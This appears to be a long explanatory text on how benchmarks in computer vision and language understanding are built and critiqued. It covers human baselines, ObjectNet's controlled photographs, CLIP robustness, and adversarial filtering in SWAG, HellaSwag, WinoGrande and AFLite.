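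The five labellers helped write the study, and three of them had reviewed the test pictures before. Memory is unlikely to explain the result, because the two who had not seen the pictures scored 95.7% and 97.3%. But they had 100 example pictures per class and a detailed guide, and they sometimes spent up to 40 minutes on one picture. Their scores are closer to what a determined person can achieve than to what a typical person would get. Even so, all five misidentified the same ten pictures, nine of dogs and one of a monkey.

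Models soon caught up. *When does dough become a bagel?* reports that by 2022 the best ones exceeded 97% on pictures with several valid labels. Nearly half of their apparent mistakes were acceptable answers, though human reviewers judged about 40% to be obviously wrong.

### Recognising an image in 17 milliseconds

An average score can also hide the images on which people and models differ most. In *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023) measured difficulty by how long people need to see an image to recognize the object in it. They took pictures of 50 kinds of household object from ImageNet and ObjectNet and cropped them around the object. Workers on Mechanical Turk saw each picture for 17, 50, 100, 150 or 250 milliseconds or for 10 seconds, followed by a pattern that interrupted visual processing. The workers then had unlimited time to choose one of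 the 50 names.

The experiment collected 200,382 judgements on 4,771 images. An image's minimum viewing time is the shortest duration at which most viewers name the object correctly. Only seven people saw each image at each duration, so the value for a single image is rough, but averages over many images are more reliable.

Nearly 90% of measured performance on the two datasets came from images that are easy for people. Most models did much worse on the hard images, and larger versions improved mainly on the easy ones. The CLIP models were the main exception. ObjectNet's images were about as easy as ImageNet's, even though its makers collected them under strict controls. Mayo and colleagues warn that any quick consensus labelling is likely to exclude hard images, as in the example with three annotators.

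Part of the experiment was repeated in a laboratory, with 12 people and 200 of the images. Given 10 seconds per image, they were right almost every time. The online workers had scored about 10 points lower, perhaps because they were distracted, so their score was too low. At 17 milliseconds, however, the online score was too high. It was about twice the laboratory score, probably because slow monitors at home left the picture on the screen for about twice as long as intended.

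There seems to be no published test of newer models on these images. The closest recent evidence is from *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 153 people and 20 models on 960 questions about images from ten benchmarks. In the main experiment, each question had two possible answers. People who saw the image for 80 milliseconds and then read the question were right 66.9% of the time, and 13 models did better. When people read the question first and could look at the image for as long as they liked, they scored 81.0%, and only six models did better. Those six included Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Luna, both from 2026, and the much older GPT-4.1.

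The longer viewing time is the fairer comparison, since models receive the question together with the image and have no time limit. But it can still underestimate people. V*, one of the ten benchmarks, asks about small details in large images, and its makers reported a human accuracy of 98.95%. In Kang and colleagues' experiment, people scored 60.6% on a sample of its questions, even with unlimited time and a 50% chance of guessing right. The images were at most 6.7 inches wide and people could not zoom in, so they may not have been able to see the details. If a model outscores people on such questions, the display may be part of the reason.

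### What a baseline should report

Readers usually cannot tell whether a published human baseline has problems like these. Kang and colleagues checked 101 papers that introduced benchmarks with questions about images. Just over half reported no human score, and another 28% gave a score without the number of participants. Only one paper mentioned a time limit, and only one gave the screen resolution. The experiments may still have been careful even where the papers left out these details.

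Kang and colleagues recommend giving people and models the same items, answer options and scoring. On 192 questions, restoring the benchmarks' original options alone lowered people's scores by 16 to 21 points. Declerck and colleagues also recommend publishing each person's answers, so that others can calculate an average, a vote or the best individual score.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a similar reporting standard for tests of potentially dangerous abilities in chemistry and biology. It asks developers to state how many people took the human test, how those people were recruited, and what qualifications and resources they had. Developers should also report any differences between the human test and the model's test, or explain why a human comparison would not be appropriate or feasible. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three companies'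 model reports from spring 2025 and found that they were inconsistent in following the standard as a whole.

### A human score of 100%

Small samples and unusual definitions still cause disputes over human scores. SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 trick questions and everyday reasoning problems, has a human baseline of 83.7% from nine people. Its makers used to say on its website that these people outperformed every tested model, including Claude Fable at 81.9%, but have since crossed that claim out.

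The ARC-AGI benchmarks test whether AI systems can solve unfamiliar puzzles that people supposedly find easy. The human score on ARC-AGI-2 is disputed. The leaderboard lists a human panel at 100%, but a post on the forum LessWrong, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, argues that the benchmark's technical report implies a score of about 53% for people. A puzzle could enter the benchmark if at least two participants solved it, so the panel could score 100% without any one person solving every puzzle.

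As *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* points out, some very hard puzzles would pass this filter by luck. Suppose that nine people independently try a puzzle that only one person in nine can solve. The probability that at least two of them succeed is

1 − (8/9)⁹ − 9 × (1/9) × (8/9)⁸ ≈ 26%.

A model that scores 70% on such a benchmark would be below the listed human score but well above the average person.

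The next version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of games without instructions. A system's score depends on how many levels it completes and how many actions it needs compared with people, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*. The baseline for each level was originally the second-best human player. In 2026, ARC Prize changed it to the median player because a single unusually efficient or lucky run could set the standard, as *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains. If the second-best player finished a level in 20 actions and the median player in 30, a system that needed 30 would have fallen short of the old baseline but would match the new one. The change raised scores only slightly.

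It also leaves open an objection from a forum user, momom2, who complained in *momom2's shortform* that the benchmark takes its baseline only from people who solved a game and then defines human performance as 100%. People who give up on a level have no action count for completing it. If the median leaves them out, it describes a typical successful player, who may be much better than a typical person.

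## What happens when background, rotation and viewpoint are controlled?

People recognise the objects in ObjectNet about as easily as those in ImageNet, but the leading image classifiers of 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. Barbu and colleagues built ObjectNet to test how well models recognise objects without clues from the setting. Mayo, Lu and colleagues (2022) note in *Growing ObjectNet* that web photographs show plates in kitchens but not in messy bedrooms, rarely show chairs on their sides, and hardly ever show a plate at eye level. Barbu and colleagues therefore paid people to photograph objects in these less common settings, positions and views.

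### Photographs taken to order

Barbu and colleagues listed 420 common household objects. They dropped 55 as unsuitable, for example because people could not move them easily or safely, and 52 as too rare. This left 313 classes, 113 of which are also in ImageNet.

Workers on Mechanical Turk took the photographs at home with their phones. Each worker saw a list of ten objects and chose one that was in the house, or asked for ten more. The software offered less-photographed objects more often, which kept the classes similar in size. It then assigned the worker one of four rooms (kitchen, living room, bedroom or bathroom), one of three viewpoints (from above, at 45 degrees or from the side) and one of 50 rotations.

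Rotations are hard to describe in words, so the phone showed workers a box with labelled faces, such as the front and top of a chair. An animation turned the box from the object's usual position to the assigned one. The box then stayed on the camera screen while the worker lined up the real object with it. Workers could match the rotation to within about 20 degrees.

The workers read a description of one to four words but saw no sample picture, because a picture of a particular chair might have led them to look for similar chairs. Barbu and colleagues showed them rough sketches only for forks and spoons, because people disagreed about how to label the faces of these objects.

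5,982 workers sent in 95,824 pictures. Barbu and colleagues had every picture checked by hand and kept 50,000, as many as in ImageNet's test set. In 23% of the pictures, the worker had photographed a screen instead of a real object. Many workers shared one location, which affected 20% of the pictures and would have made the same backgrounds keep recurring. About 10% showed the wrong room, a face or private information. The checkers had instructions to reject only pictures that clearly broke the rules, because a stricter check would also have removed objects that are merely hard to recognise.

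### How random assignment breaks the link

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of the plates in web photographs are in kitchens, but only 10% of the pillows. If the two objects are equally common, something in a kitchen is eight times as likely to be a plate as a pillow, and a model can profit from this without looking at the object. With random assignment, about 25% of the plates and 25% of the pillows are in kitchens, so the kitchen favours neither answer. In general, if

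p(room | class) = p(room),

then it follows from Bayes' rule that

p(class | room) = p(class).

A model trained on ImageNet may still associate plates with kitchens. On ObjectNet, this association will help it recognize plates in kitchens but make it worse at recognizing plates in bedrooms and pillows in kitchens.

The control works for the dataset as a whole, but most combinations of room, viewpoint and rotation are missing for any given class of object. Four rooms, three viewpoints and 50 rotations make 600 combinations, and a class has only about 160 pictures on average. Rejecting pictures can also restore some of the link between objects and their usual backgrounds. For example, if workers often ignored requests to photograph an ironing board in the bathroom, the checkers would have removed their pictures, leaving too few ironing boards in bathrooms.

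### A test without a training set

Unlike most benchmarks, ObjectNet has no training set, and its licence forbids anyone to update a model's parameters on its pictures.

Barbu and colleagues also put a one-pixel red border around every published picture, which testers remove just before giving the picture to a model. If ObjectNet pictures end up in a training set, the border makes the copies recognisable, and anyone can look for them with a reverse image search. Researchers had already found one such leak, an overlap between ImageNet and a popular dataset of bird photographs.

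The border can reveal a leak but not prevent one, and outsiders can't use it to check for leaks if a company keeps its training data secret. The licence also does not stop developers from using ObjectNet scores to choose how they train a model. In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe refining the training of an image model at Meta while tracking its accuracy on ImageNet and several shifted tests, including ObjectNet. One change was to crop the training pictures heavily, vary their brightness and mirror some of them, which raised the ObjectNet score by 2.4 points. The improvement may well carry over to other photographs, but part of it could be an adaptivity gap.

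### A drop of 40 to 45 points

Barbu and colleagues tested six classifiers trained on ImageNet, from AlexNet (2012) to PNASNet (2018). On the 113 shared classes, accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, more than three times the drop on ImageNetV2. Newer models did better on both ImageNet and ObjectNet, but the gap stayed about the same. ResNet-152 (2016) identified only 29% of the objects. In a preliminary test, seven people scored about 95%, but they were asked which objects were present in the scene, a slightly different task from choosing one label.

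Barbu and colleagues compared ResNet-152's accuracy under different conditions to find out whether the controls explained the drop. The difference between the best and worst conditions was about 15 points for background, 20 for rotation and 15 for viewpoint. When they kept only the conditions in which the model did better, its accuracy rose to nearly its ImageNet level.

These differences are weaker evidence than they seem, because Barbu and colleagues ranked the conditions separately for each class, from highest to lowest accuracy, before averaging over the classes. This produces a gap even if the conditions make no difference. A class with 160 pictures has about 40 per room. If the model's true accuracy is 29% in every room, the score for one room has a standard deviation of

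√(0.29 × 0.71 / 40) ≈ 7.2 points.

The best of four such scores exceeds the worst by about 2.06 standard deviations on average, or 15 points, which is as large as the reported difference. The gap due to chance is smaller for classes that the model nearly always gets wrong, so the room probably has some effect, but the published figure does not show how much. Selecting the favourable conditions after seeing the scores has the same flaw. Selecting them on half of the pictures and measuring accuracy on the other half would be better.

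The overall drop does not depend on this ranking. But ObjectNet also differs from ImageNet in ways that Barbu and colleagues did not vary, such as phone cameras, indoor lighting and objects that nobody chose for their looks. In a cleaner experiment, the same workers would also have photographed the same objects wherever and however they liked. The difference in accuracy between the two sets of pictures would have measured the effect of the controls.

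Barbu and colleagues gave further support to their argument that the controls made ObjectNet hard. They made a one-time exception to their rule against training on ObjectNet and retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on some of its pictures.

| Training pictures per class | Accuracy, 113 shared classes | Accuracy, all 313 classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29% | – |
| 8 | 39% | 23% |
| 16 | 45% | 28% |
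| 64 | 50% | 31% |

Training on eight pictures per class raised accuracy by about 37 points on average on 11 other datasets, but by only 10 points on ObjectNet. Barbu and colleagues think that a model can quickly learn the typical backgrounds and angles of an ordinary dataset, whereas ObjectNet has few such regularities to learn. This fits the results, but the comparison is loose. The gains on the other datasets seem to be measured from a classifier trained on one picture per class, while ResNet-152 had already learned the shared classes from ImageNet and had less left to gain. Retraining only the last layer also lets a network recombine its existing features but not learn new ones.

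### Hard to recognise or hard to find?

Borji (2021), in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, objected that the ObjectNet experiment mixed up two tasks. An ImageNet picture usually shows a single object from close up, while many ObjectNet pictures show several. If the label is "chair", a model that correctly names a lamp behind the chair is marked wrong.

Borji drew a box around the target object in all 18,574 pictures of the shared classes and gave the models only what was inside the box. Their accuracy was 10 to 15 points higher than Barbu and colleagues had reported for the full pictures, and 20 to 30 points higher than in Borji's own tests on the full pictures. Borji's full-picture scores were lower than the original ones, possibly because he did not average the models' answers over several altered copies of each picture. The effect was especially large for bananas, where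 one model's accuracy rose from 27% to 70%.

A substantial part of the drop disappears if a person first points out the object and the picture is cropped to it. This is compatible with Barbu and colleagues' explanation, since cropping also removes most of the background, which they controlled. Cropping also enlarges the object, and Borji's main comparison does not separate these effects. Even on the cropped pictures, the models did much worse than on ImageNet. Borji calculated that adding 25 points to the best original score would still not close the gap.

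Both scores matter to a buyer. The cropped score better predicts how a model will perform in a warehouse scanner that scans one item at a time. A household robot has to find the mug among the dishes, so the score on full pictures is a better guide to its performance.

### The gap that showed no sign of closing

In 2019, Barbu and colleagues wrote that the gap between the two datasets "does not show signs of closing". They expected the benefits of more data to level off and suggested that the next large improvement might come from networks designed to handle changes in viewpoint, rotation and background.

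More training data helped a great deal. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) compared versions of the same network trained on 1.28 million, 14.2 million and 300 million pictures. They scored 36.0%, 47.0% and 58.7% on the shared ObjectNet classes. The network also had to be large, because small ones gained little from the extra data and sometimes got worse.

The next big step was CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned web pictures. CLIP can classify pictures without labelled examples by comparing each picture with the names of the classes. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) reports that CLIP scored 72.3% on ObjectNet this way. Meta's Perception Encoder, a later model of the same type, reached 88.2%, which seems to be the highest published score. Google's SigLIP 2 reached 88.0%.

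Developers can also fit a simple classifier to ImageNet's labelled pictures, using features a model has already learned. *DINOv3* (2025) reports this test for many models, including the DINOv3 model, which learned from pictures without any text. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 classes and on the 113 ObjectNet classes shared with ImageNet.

| Model | How it learned the class labels | ImageNet | ObjectNet |
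|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | From class names | 76.2% | 72.3% |
| CLIP | From ImageNet's training set | 85.4% | 66.2% |
| Perception Encoder | From class names | 85.4% | 88.2% |
| Perception Encoder | From ImageNet's training set | 89.3% | 80.2% |
| DINOv2 | From ImageNet's training set | 87.3% | 66.4% |
| DINOv3 | From ImageNet's training set | 88.4% | 79.0% |

The ObjectNet test has easier classes than ImageNet, so the third row does not show that the gap has reversed. ImageNet has 1,000 possible answers, including many similar breeds of dog, while the ObjectNet test has 113 household objects. On all 313 ObjectNet classes, Perception Encoder scored 79.0%. But ResNet-152 had the same advantage of easier classes and scored only 29%, so most of the original gap has closed. As a rough comparison, the best score on the shared classes is now about 7 points below the preliminary human score.

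Comparisons within a column are safer. Fitting CLIP to ImageNet raised its ImageNet score by 9.2 points but lowered its ObjectNet score by 6.1. About 2.3 points of this loss came from using ImageNet's class names instead of ObjectNet's own, and the remaining 3.8 came from the fitting itself. Perception Encoder shows the same pattern, though its two rows come from different studies. A model would behave like this if some clues it learned from ImageNet's training set failed on ObjectNet, but the CLIP paper leaves open whether that is the reason.

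DINOv2 and DINOv3 differ by only 1.1 points on ImageNet but by 12.6 on ObjectNet. Someone choosing between them by ImageNet score would have seen almost no reason to prefer the newer model.

### Robustness or wider training data?

A model may score better on ObjectNet because it has learned to recognise a chair from any angle, including angles it has never seen, or because its training data included more chairs from odd angles. The CLIP paper suggests that wider data matters more. It says that CLIP does little to fix the weakness of neural networks on unfamiliar data, and that training on so many varied pictures mainly means that less of the test data is unfamiliar. For example, almost nothing in CLIP's training data resembled MNIST's handwritten digits, and CLIP scored 88% on them, less than a very simple classifier trained on their raw pixels.

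CLIP could not have memorised ObjectNet, since its training data is older than ObjectNet's pictures, but the dates don't rule this out for later models. CLIP may still have trained on near-copies of test pictures. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) suggests that similar training pictures explain part of CLIP's success on shifted tests, though its analysis used only a small part of the training data.

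Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested whether CLIP does well because its training data contains near-copies of the test pictures. They started with about 200 million web pictures plus ImageNet's training set. For each ObjectNet picture, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet and removed every web picture that was even more similar, 266,025 in total. A small version of CLIP trained on the rest scored 43.7% on ObjectNet, compared with 44.0% before the removal, so the near-copies had hardly helped. On a test made of sketches, the same procedure removed 8.3 million pictures and reduced accuracy from 50.2% to 44.8%, which shows that the method can detect an effect.

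The data may still have had a broader effect. The remaining 200 million pictures presumably contained many objects in untidy rooms and at odd angles, just none that closely matched a test picture. Mayilvahanan and colleagues think the scale and variety of the data led the model to learn more general features, but they did not test which property was responsible.

Learning from captions does not seem to be the explanation. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) describes models trained like CLIP, but on ImageNet pictures with their captions. On ObjectNet and most of the other shifted tests, these models did about as well as ordinary classifiers with the same ImageNet accuracy, and much worse than OpenAI's CLIP. DINOv3 also did well, at 79.0%, without any text.

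Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, question whether CLIP-like models are unusually robust at all. Researchers usually measure this as

extra robustness = accuracy on the shifted test − accuracy predicted from an ordinary test,

where the prediction comes from the line that fits other models' scores. The ordinary test is nearly always ImageNet, which puts models trained on ImageNet at an advantage there and makes their later drop look worse. Shi and colleagues compared ImageNet models with CLIP-like models trained on 15 million pictures from Flickr. On ImageNetV2, the Flickr models looked more robust if the prediction used ImageNet accuracy, but the ImageNet models looked more robust if it used accuracy on Flickr pictures. When Shi and colleagues based the prediction on both accuracies,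 the apparent advantage of CLIP-like models shrank on their shifted tests, which included ObjectNet.

The higher ObjectNet scores are the same whether they come from wider training data or deeper robustness. A user whose photographs resemble something in a web-scale training set benefits equally from either. The difference matters for unusual images, such as those from a new type of medical scanner, because performance on ObjectNet's household objects gives little idea of how a model will do on such images.

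### What the controls left out, and what they cost

Barbu and colleagues could include only objects that people can move around at home. Nothing in ObjectNet is very large, very small, dangerous or fixed to a wall, and the workers could not damage the objects. A model's ObjectNet score therefore does not show how well it recognises a crushed can or a lorry on its side.

Some links between the class and other features also remain. Certain objects usually have a particular colour, and people hold some objects more often than others. Borji found that safety pins were the easiest class for almost every model, and that their pictures typically showed a single pin in someone's hand, at about the same distance from the camera. The software chose rotations at random, but a mug is easier to balance on its side than a bicycle, so the rotations in the pictures still depend partly on the object. The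 labelled box may also have steered workers towards certain designs, such as chairs with an obvious front.

Workers took about a minute and a half per picture and earned about $10 an hour on average. Wages for the 95,824 pictures therefore came to roughly $24,000, or 48 cents for each picture that passed the checks. The checking and the software cost extra. At the same rate, a controlled training set as large as ImageNet's 1.28 million pictures would cost about $600,000 in wages. This is a modest sum for a large AI company, but the web-scale datasets behind the best ObjectNet scores are hundreds or thousands of times larger than ImageNet.

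### Controls in other datasets

ObjectNet's creators have reused its pictures for other tasks. For Spoken ObjectNet, workers described the pictures aloud, which produced longer and more complex descriptions than typing. Mayo and colleagues reported in 2022 that models' performance dropped even more when they had to match pictures with these descriptions than it had when they named objects. The team was also planning a version with partly hidden objects. In early experiments, models adapted fairly easily when software covered part of an object, but not when a real object blocked the view. Controls that are easy to add with software may therefore miss the difficulty that matters in real use.

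Controls take much less work in simulation, because a program can change one thing and keep everything else the same. LIBERO-Plus does this for robots by varying the camera position, the background, the lighting and four other factors in a set of simulated tasks. *StellaVLA* (2026) compares ten systems that were trained only on the original tasks. The table gives the success rates of four of them.

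| System | Original tasks | New camera position | New background | New lighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 1.1% | 25.3% | 4.4% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 78.5% | 79.6% |
| π0-FAST | 85.5% | 66.4% | 67.7% | 73.0% |
| StellaVLA | 98.8% | 70.5% | 95.2% | 95.7% |

Moving the camera lowered π0's performance far more than changing the background or the lighting. ObjectNet cannot isolate causes this clearly because its pictures differ from ImageNet's in many ways at once. Scores on the original tasks also predicted poorly which system would cope with a new camera position. π0 beat π0-FAST by almost 9 points on those tasks but trailed it by about 50 when the camera moved. These simulated tests are limited because their scenes are simpler than real ones. Barbu and colleagues chose real photographs for ObjectNet partly because models of the time found simulated images much easier.

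The leading general-purpose models of 2026 also do worse when a test changes, though there seem to be no published ObjectNet scores for them. *AdaLoop* (2026) tested several on VisRO, a set of 24 visual tasks including jigsaws, paper folding and views of three-dimensional shapes. GPT-6 Astra scored 92.6% on the standard version and 80.6% on a shifted one. Gemini 4 Argon fell from 87.6% to 73.0%, and Claude Opus 5.5 from 71.3% to 48.7%. None of them was trained on VisRO's examples for this test, so the standard version was not a same-distribution test for them. The shifted tasks may also be harder, and it is impossible to tell how much of the drop that explains without human scores on both versions.

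## Can clues be filtered, edited or written out of a test?

ObjectNet could include photos of a mug in a bathroom because the room doesn't change what the object is. Text benchmarks can't randomize words in the same way, because changing the words changes the meaning. Their makers have instead tried using a model to filter out items it answers too easily, editing items so that the answer changes but the clue stays, and paying people to write items that a model gets wrong.

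### Choosing wrong answers that fool a model

*SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) introduced adversarial filtering, which removes or replaces material that a chosen model handles too easily. SWAG has 113,000 questions made from video captions. One begins "On stage, a woman takes a seat at the piano. She", and the reader picks one of four endings. The correct ending is the rest of the real caption, "nervously sets her fingers on the keys". People who write wrong answers leave clues, as SNLI had shown, so Zellers and colleagues had a language model write 1,023 wrong endings per question and used a program to choose among them.

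The program began with nine of these endings for each question. It split the questions at random, trained a classifier on 80% of them to tell real endings from machine-written ones, and ran it on the other 20%. A machine-written ending counted as easy if the classifier rated it below the real one. The program replaced two easy endings per question with unused ones that the classifier rated higher. It repeated the process with a new split each time until the classifier's accuracy stopped falling.

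The classifier combined four simple models based on style, such as length, word choice and how predictable the text was. Its accuracy fell from about 60% to nearly chance. After workers checked the endings, people scored 88% and the best models of the time scored less than 60%.

BERT soon reached 86% on SWAG. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) investigated how in *HellaSwag* by training and testing it on the endings alone. It still scored 74.8%, and 60.4% when they also shuffled the words in each ending, compared with 25% for guessing. The machine-written endings evidently differed from the real ones in ways that the four simple models had missed. Using BERT as the classifier to filter endings did not solve the problem. Its accuracy on endings from SWAG's language model never fell below about 75%, apparently because too few of them were convincing.

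For HellaSwag, Zellers and colleagues generated the wrong endings with a better language model, OpenAI's first GPT, and added questions from the how-to website WikiHow. On the video captions, the filter now worked so well that BERT scored 25.5%, but people scored only 60% because some of the wrong endings were reasonable. Workers replaced those endings over several rounds, which raised the human score to 94% but made the questions easier for BERT. On the finished benchmark of 70,000 questions, BERT scored 47.3% and people 95.6%. The human figure is a vote of five workers on questions that the team had kept partly for high agreement, so a typical person would probably score lower.

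### HellaSwag six years later

Developers still report HellaSwag scores. Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash check HellaSwag's 10,042 public validation questions for faults. Gemini found grammatical errors or typos in the wrong endings of 68.6% of the questions, and wrong endings that were implausible regardless of the question in 85.1%. One such ending recommends "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats" for a car. In 8.0% of the questions, more than one ending was acceptable. On a sample, Gemini agreed with human annotators about as often as the annotators agreed with each other.

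Chizhov and colleagues then removed the questions and gave ten models only the endings. On average, 68% of the models' choices stayed the same, from which Chizhov and colleagues conclude that the question plays no decisive role in about 68% of cases. This doesn't follow, because a model can reach the same answer in two ways. Qwen 2.5, with 32 billion parameters, was right on 92% of the items with the question and on 70% without it. If these successes were unrelated, it would be right both times on

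0.92 × 0.70 ≈ 64%

of the items, and the actual figure was 67%. So the overlap is only slightly larger than one would expect from a model that always used the question when it had one.

The 70% itself is much stronger evidence against the benchmark. The filter removed the clues that BERT could find in 2019, but later models can find others. Even a small model reached 87% from the endings alone after the special training described earlier.

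Correcting a test's language may not remove its clues. PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge with two options per question, has a manually corrected successor, Global PIQA. In its English part, 3% of the questions have grammatical faults, compared with 20% in PIQA. Yet Gemma 3, a model from Google, scored 79.7% on the English part without seeing the questions and 84.6% with them. These figures are imprecise because that part has only 100 items.

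### Removing whole items

Replacing wrong answers works only if a program can generate plenty of them. AFLite, short for "lightweight adversarial filtering", removes whole items instead. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues developed it in *WinoGrande* (2019) for a test in which the reader must work out whom or what a sentence refers to. In one item, Robert wakes up at nine and Samuel at six, and the reader must decide which of them has less time to get ready for school. Changing "less" to "more" changes the answer from Robert to Samuel. Workers wrote such sentences in pairs, and 53,000 sentences passed a check by other workers.

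AFLite first needs a numerical description of each item. Sakaguchi and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on 6,000 items, which they then discarded, and used it to describe the remaining 47,000. Next, they drew 10,000 items at random, trained a simple linear classifier on their descriptions and had it predict the answers to all the others. They did this 64 times and gave each item i the score

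p(i) = correct predictions for i / all predictions for i.

Each item is left out of the training sample in about 50 of the 64 draws. If the classifiers get it right in 45 of those, the item scores 0.9. AFLite removes the 500 items with the highest scores, provided they score at least 0.75, and then repeats the process with the rest. It stops when fewer than 500 items reach that threshold. For WinoGrande, this left 12,282 items.

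AFLite can find clues that depend on more than one word. In one item it removed, William could climb only beginner walls while Jason climbed advanced ones, because he was very weak. "Weak" and "beginner" are both unfavourable, so a model can work out who "he" is by matching the tone. On the filtered test, the best model scored 79.1% and people scored 94.0%.

In the audit by Chizhov and colleagues, Gemma 3 scored 49.8% on WinoGrande without the sentences, which is about chance. We can learn little about AFLite from this score, because AFLite removed clues from the sentences, and the answer options are single words that could hardly have contained any.

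### Does the filter remove clues or just hard-won points?

In *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) applied AFLite to existing benchmarks, including SNLI. They cut SNLI's 550,000 training pairs to 92,000 and filtered the test pairs too. As a control, they also trained models on 92,000 pairs drawn at random.

| | All pairs | Random subset | Filtered by RoBERTa |
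|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 88.3% | 62.6% |
| BERT | 91.3% | 87.6% | 57.0% |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0% | 70.4% | 48.5% |
| People | 88.1% | 88.1% | 77.8% |

The third row shows that filtering removed many of the clues in the hypotheses, though 48.5% is still well above the 33% or so expected from guessing. The human score also fell by about 10 points, so the filter had removed some items that were easy for reasons other than these clues.

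After filtering, RoBERTa went from 4.5 points above people to 15.2 points below them. But the gap depends on the filter. When Le Bras and colleagues filtered with descriptions from an older, weaker model, RoBERTa scored 78.9% and people 82.3%, a gap of only 3.4 points. A test built from items that are hard to classify from RoBERTa's own descriptions is bound to make RoBERTa look worse.

Tests that other researchers wrote give better evidence that AFLite removes real shortcuts. HANS includes pairs in which the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise but does not follow from it. After training on all of SNLI, RoBERTa got 28.2% of these right. Training on the 182,000 pairs kept by a milder filter raised this to 46.3%, while training on a random subset of the same size lowered it to 19.6%. Filtering had apparently made the model rely less on word overlap, although its accuracy was still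 slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

Filtering helped less with images. Networks trained on the hardest 40% of ImageNet scored 10.4% on a set of unusual photographs, compared with 8.5% for networks trained on a random 40%. Networks trained on the full training set scored 20.6%, so the harm from having fewer pictures outweighed the benefit of choosing harder ones.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, examined whether filtered tests still rank models sensibly. They used each of 18 language models in turn to filter four tests, then compared all 18 on what remained. On the full MultiNLI test, most models scored between 80% and 90%. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, and their scores were close together. The rankings changed with the choice of filter. A model nearly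 always fell several places on a test it had been used to filter, and none rose. Some of the reshuffling was probably due to chance, since a few items can change the order when scores are so close.

The filters also kept a disproportionate share of items whose labels people disagreed about, and stronger filters did so more. To see why, suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of the labels in a test are wrong. A strong model agrees with most of the correct labels but few of the wrong ones, so its filter might remove 90% of the correctly labelled items and only 10% of the others. Out of 100 items, 9.5 with correct labels and 4.5 with wrong ones would remain. About 32% of the remaining labels would be wrong, and a perfect model would score 68%. Phang and colleagues do not claim that disputed labels are wrong, since some items are truly ambiguous, but accuracy is a poor measure of ability on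 both mislabelled and ambiguous items.

### The limits of balancing

*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) describes a more basic problem with stronger filters, which applies to any attempt to remove the links between features and labels. Too little balancing leaves clues in the data, but too much also removes what the model is supposed to learn.

Balancing single words across labels does not remove clues that come from combinations of words. For example, in a set of four very short reviews, "good" and "not bad" are positive, while "bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the three words occurs once under each label, so no single word predicts the answer, as in a competency problem, but the combination "not good" still does. Here the combination predicts the label because of its meaning, but a combination can also predict it because of an accident in how people wrote the data.

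Balancing pairs of words as well would remove the accidental pairs. It would also require "not good" to be positive half the time, so a model could no longer learn what "not" does. Someone could then go on to balance groups of three words, four words and so on, up to the whole text x. At that point

p(y | x) = p(y)

for every label y, and even a perfect reader could only guess.

AFLite has the same limit, although it does not balance features one by one. It searches for the set of items on which classifiers using a given description do worst, and it does not distinguish success through a clue from success through understanding. When the descriptions come from a weak model, it probably removes mostly items that shallow clues can solve. If they came from a model that understands the task, it would remove the items that understanding can solve and keep the ambiguous and mislabelled ones. Phang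 and colleagues found low scores and disputed labels with strong filters, as one would expect near this limit.

### A filter that cannot see the picture

For questions about images there is a way around this problem. If the filter reads only the text, it cannot get an answer right by looking, so whatever it can answer is a weak test of vision. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, use this idea in what they call a test-set stress test. They split a benchmark's own questions into five parts, train the language model Qwen2-7B on the text and answers of four parts, and test it on the fifth. After five rounds, the model has answered every question without having trained on it. The result is compared with the same model's score before training:

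gain = score after training on the other parts − score without training.

| Benchmark | Without training | With training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

(Brown and colleagues calculated the gains before rounding.)

The questions in VSI-Bench are about distances, sizes and numbers of objects in videos of rooms, and CV-Bench has similar questions about pictures. Both sets of questions were generated from templates, which makes patterns in the answers easy to learn. The answer to more than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions is "2". CV-Bench has 64 questions about which of two objects is closer to the camera where one of the objects is "books", and "books" is the correct answer to 60 of them.

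MMMU, a test of specialist knowledge with pictures, has few such patterns, but OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 52.3% of its multiple-choice questions without the image. On VSI-Bench, a model may not need the picture because it can learn patterns in the test, whereas on MMMU it mostly draws on what it already knows. Removing predictable answers could help with the first problem, but the second requires questions that nobody can answer from knowledge alone.

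An ordinary test without images would not have shown this difference. Before training, Qwen2-7B scored close to chance on both MMStar (24.2) and VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions (25.5). Training raised its score by 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 points on the VSI-Bench questions.

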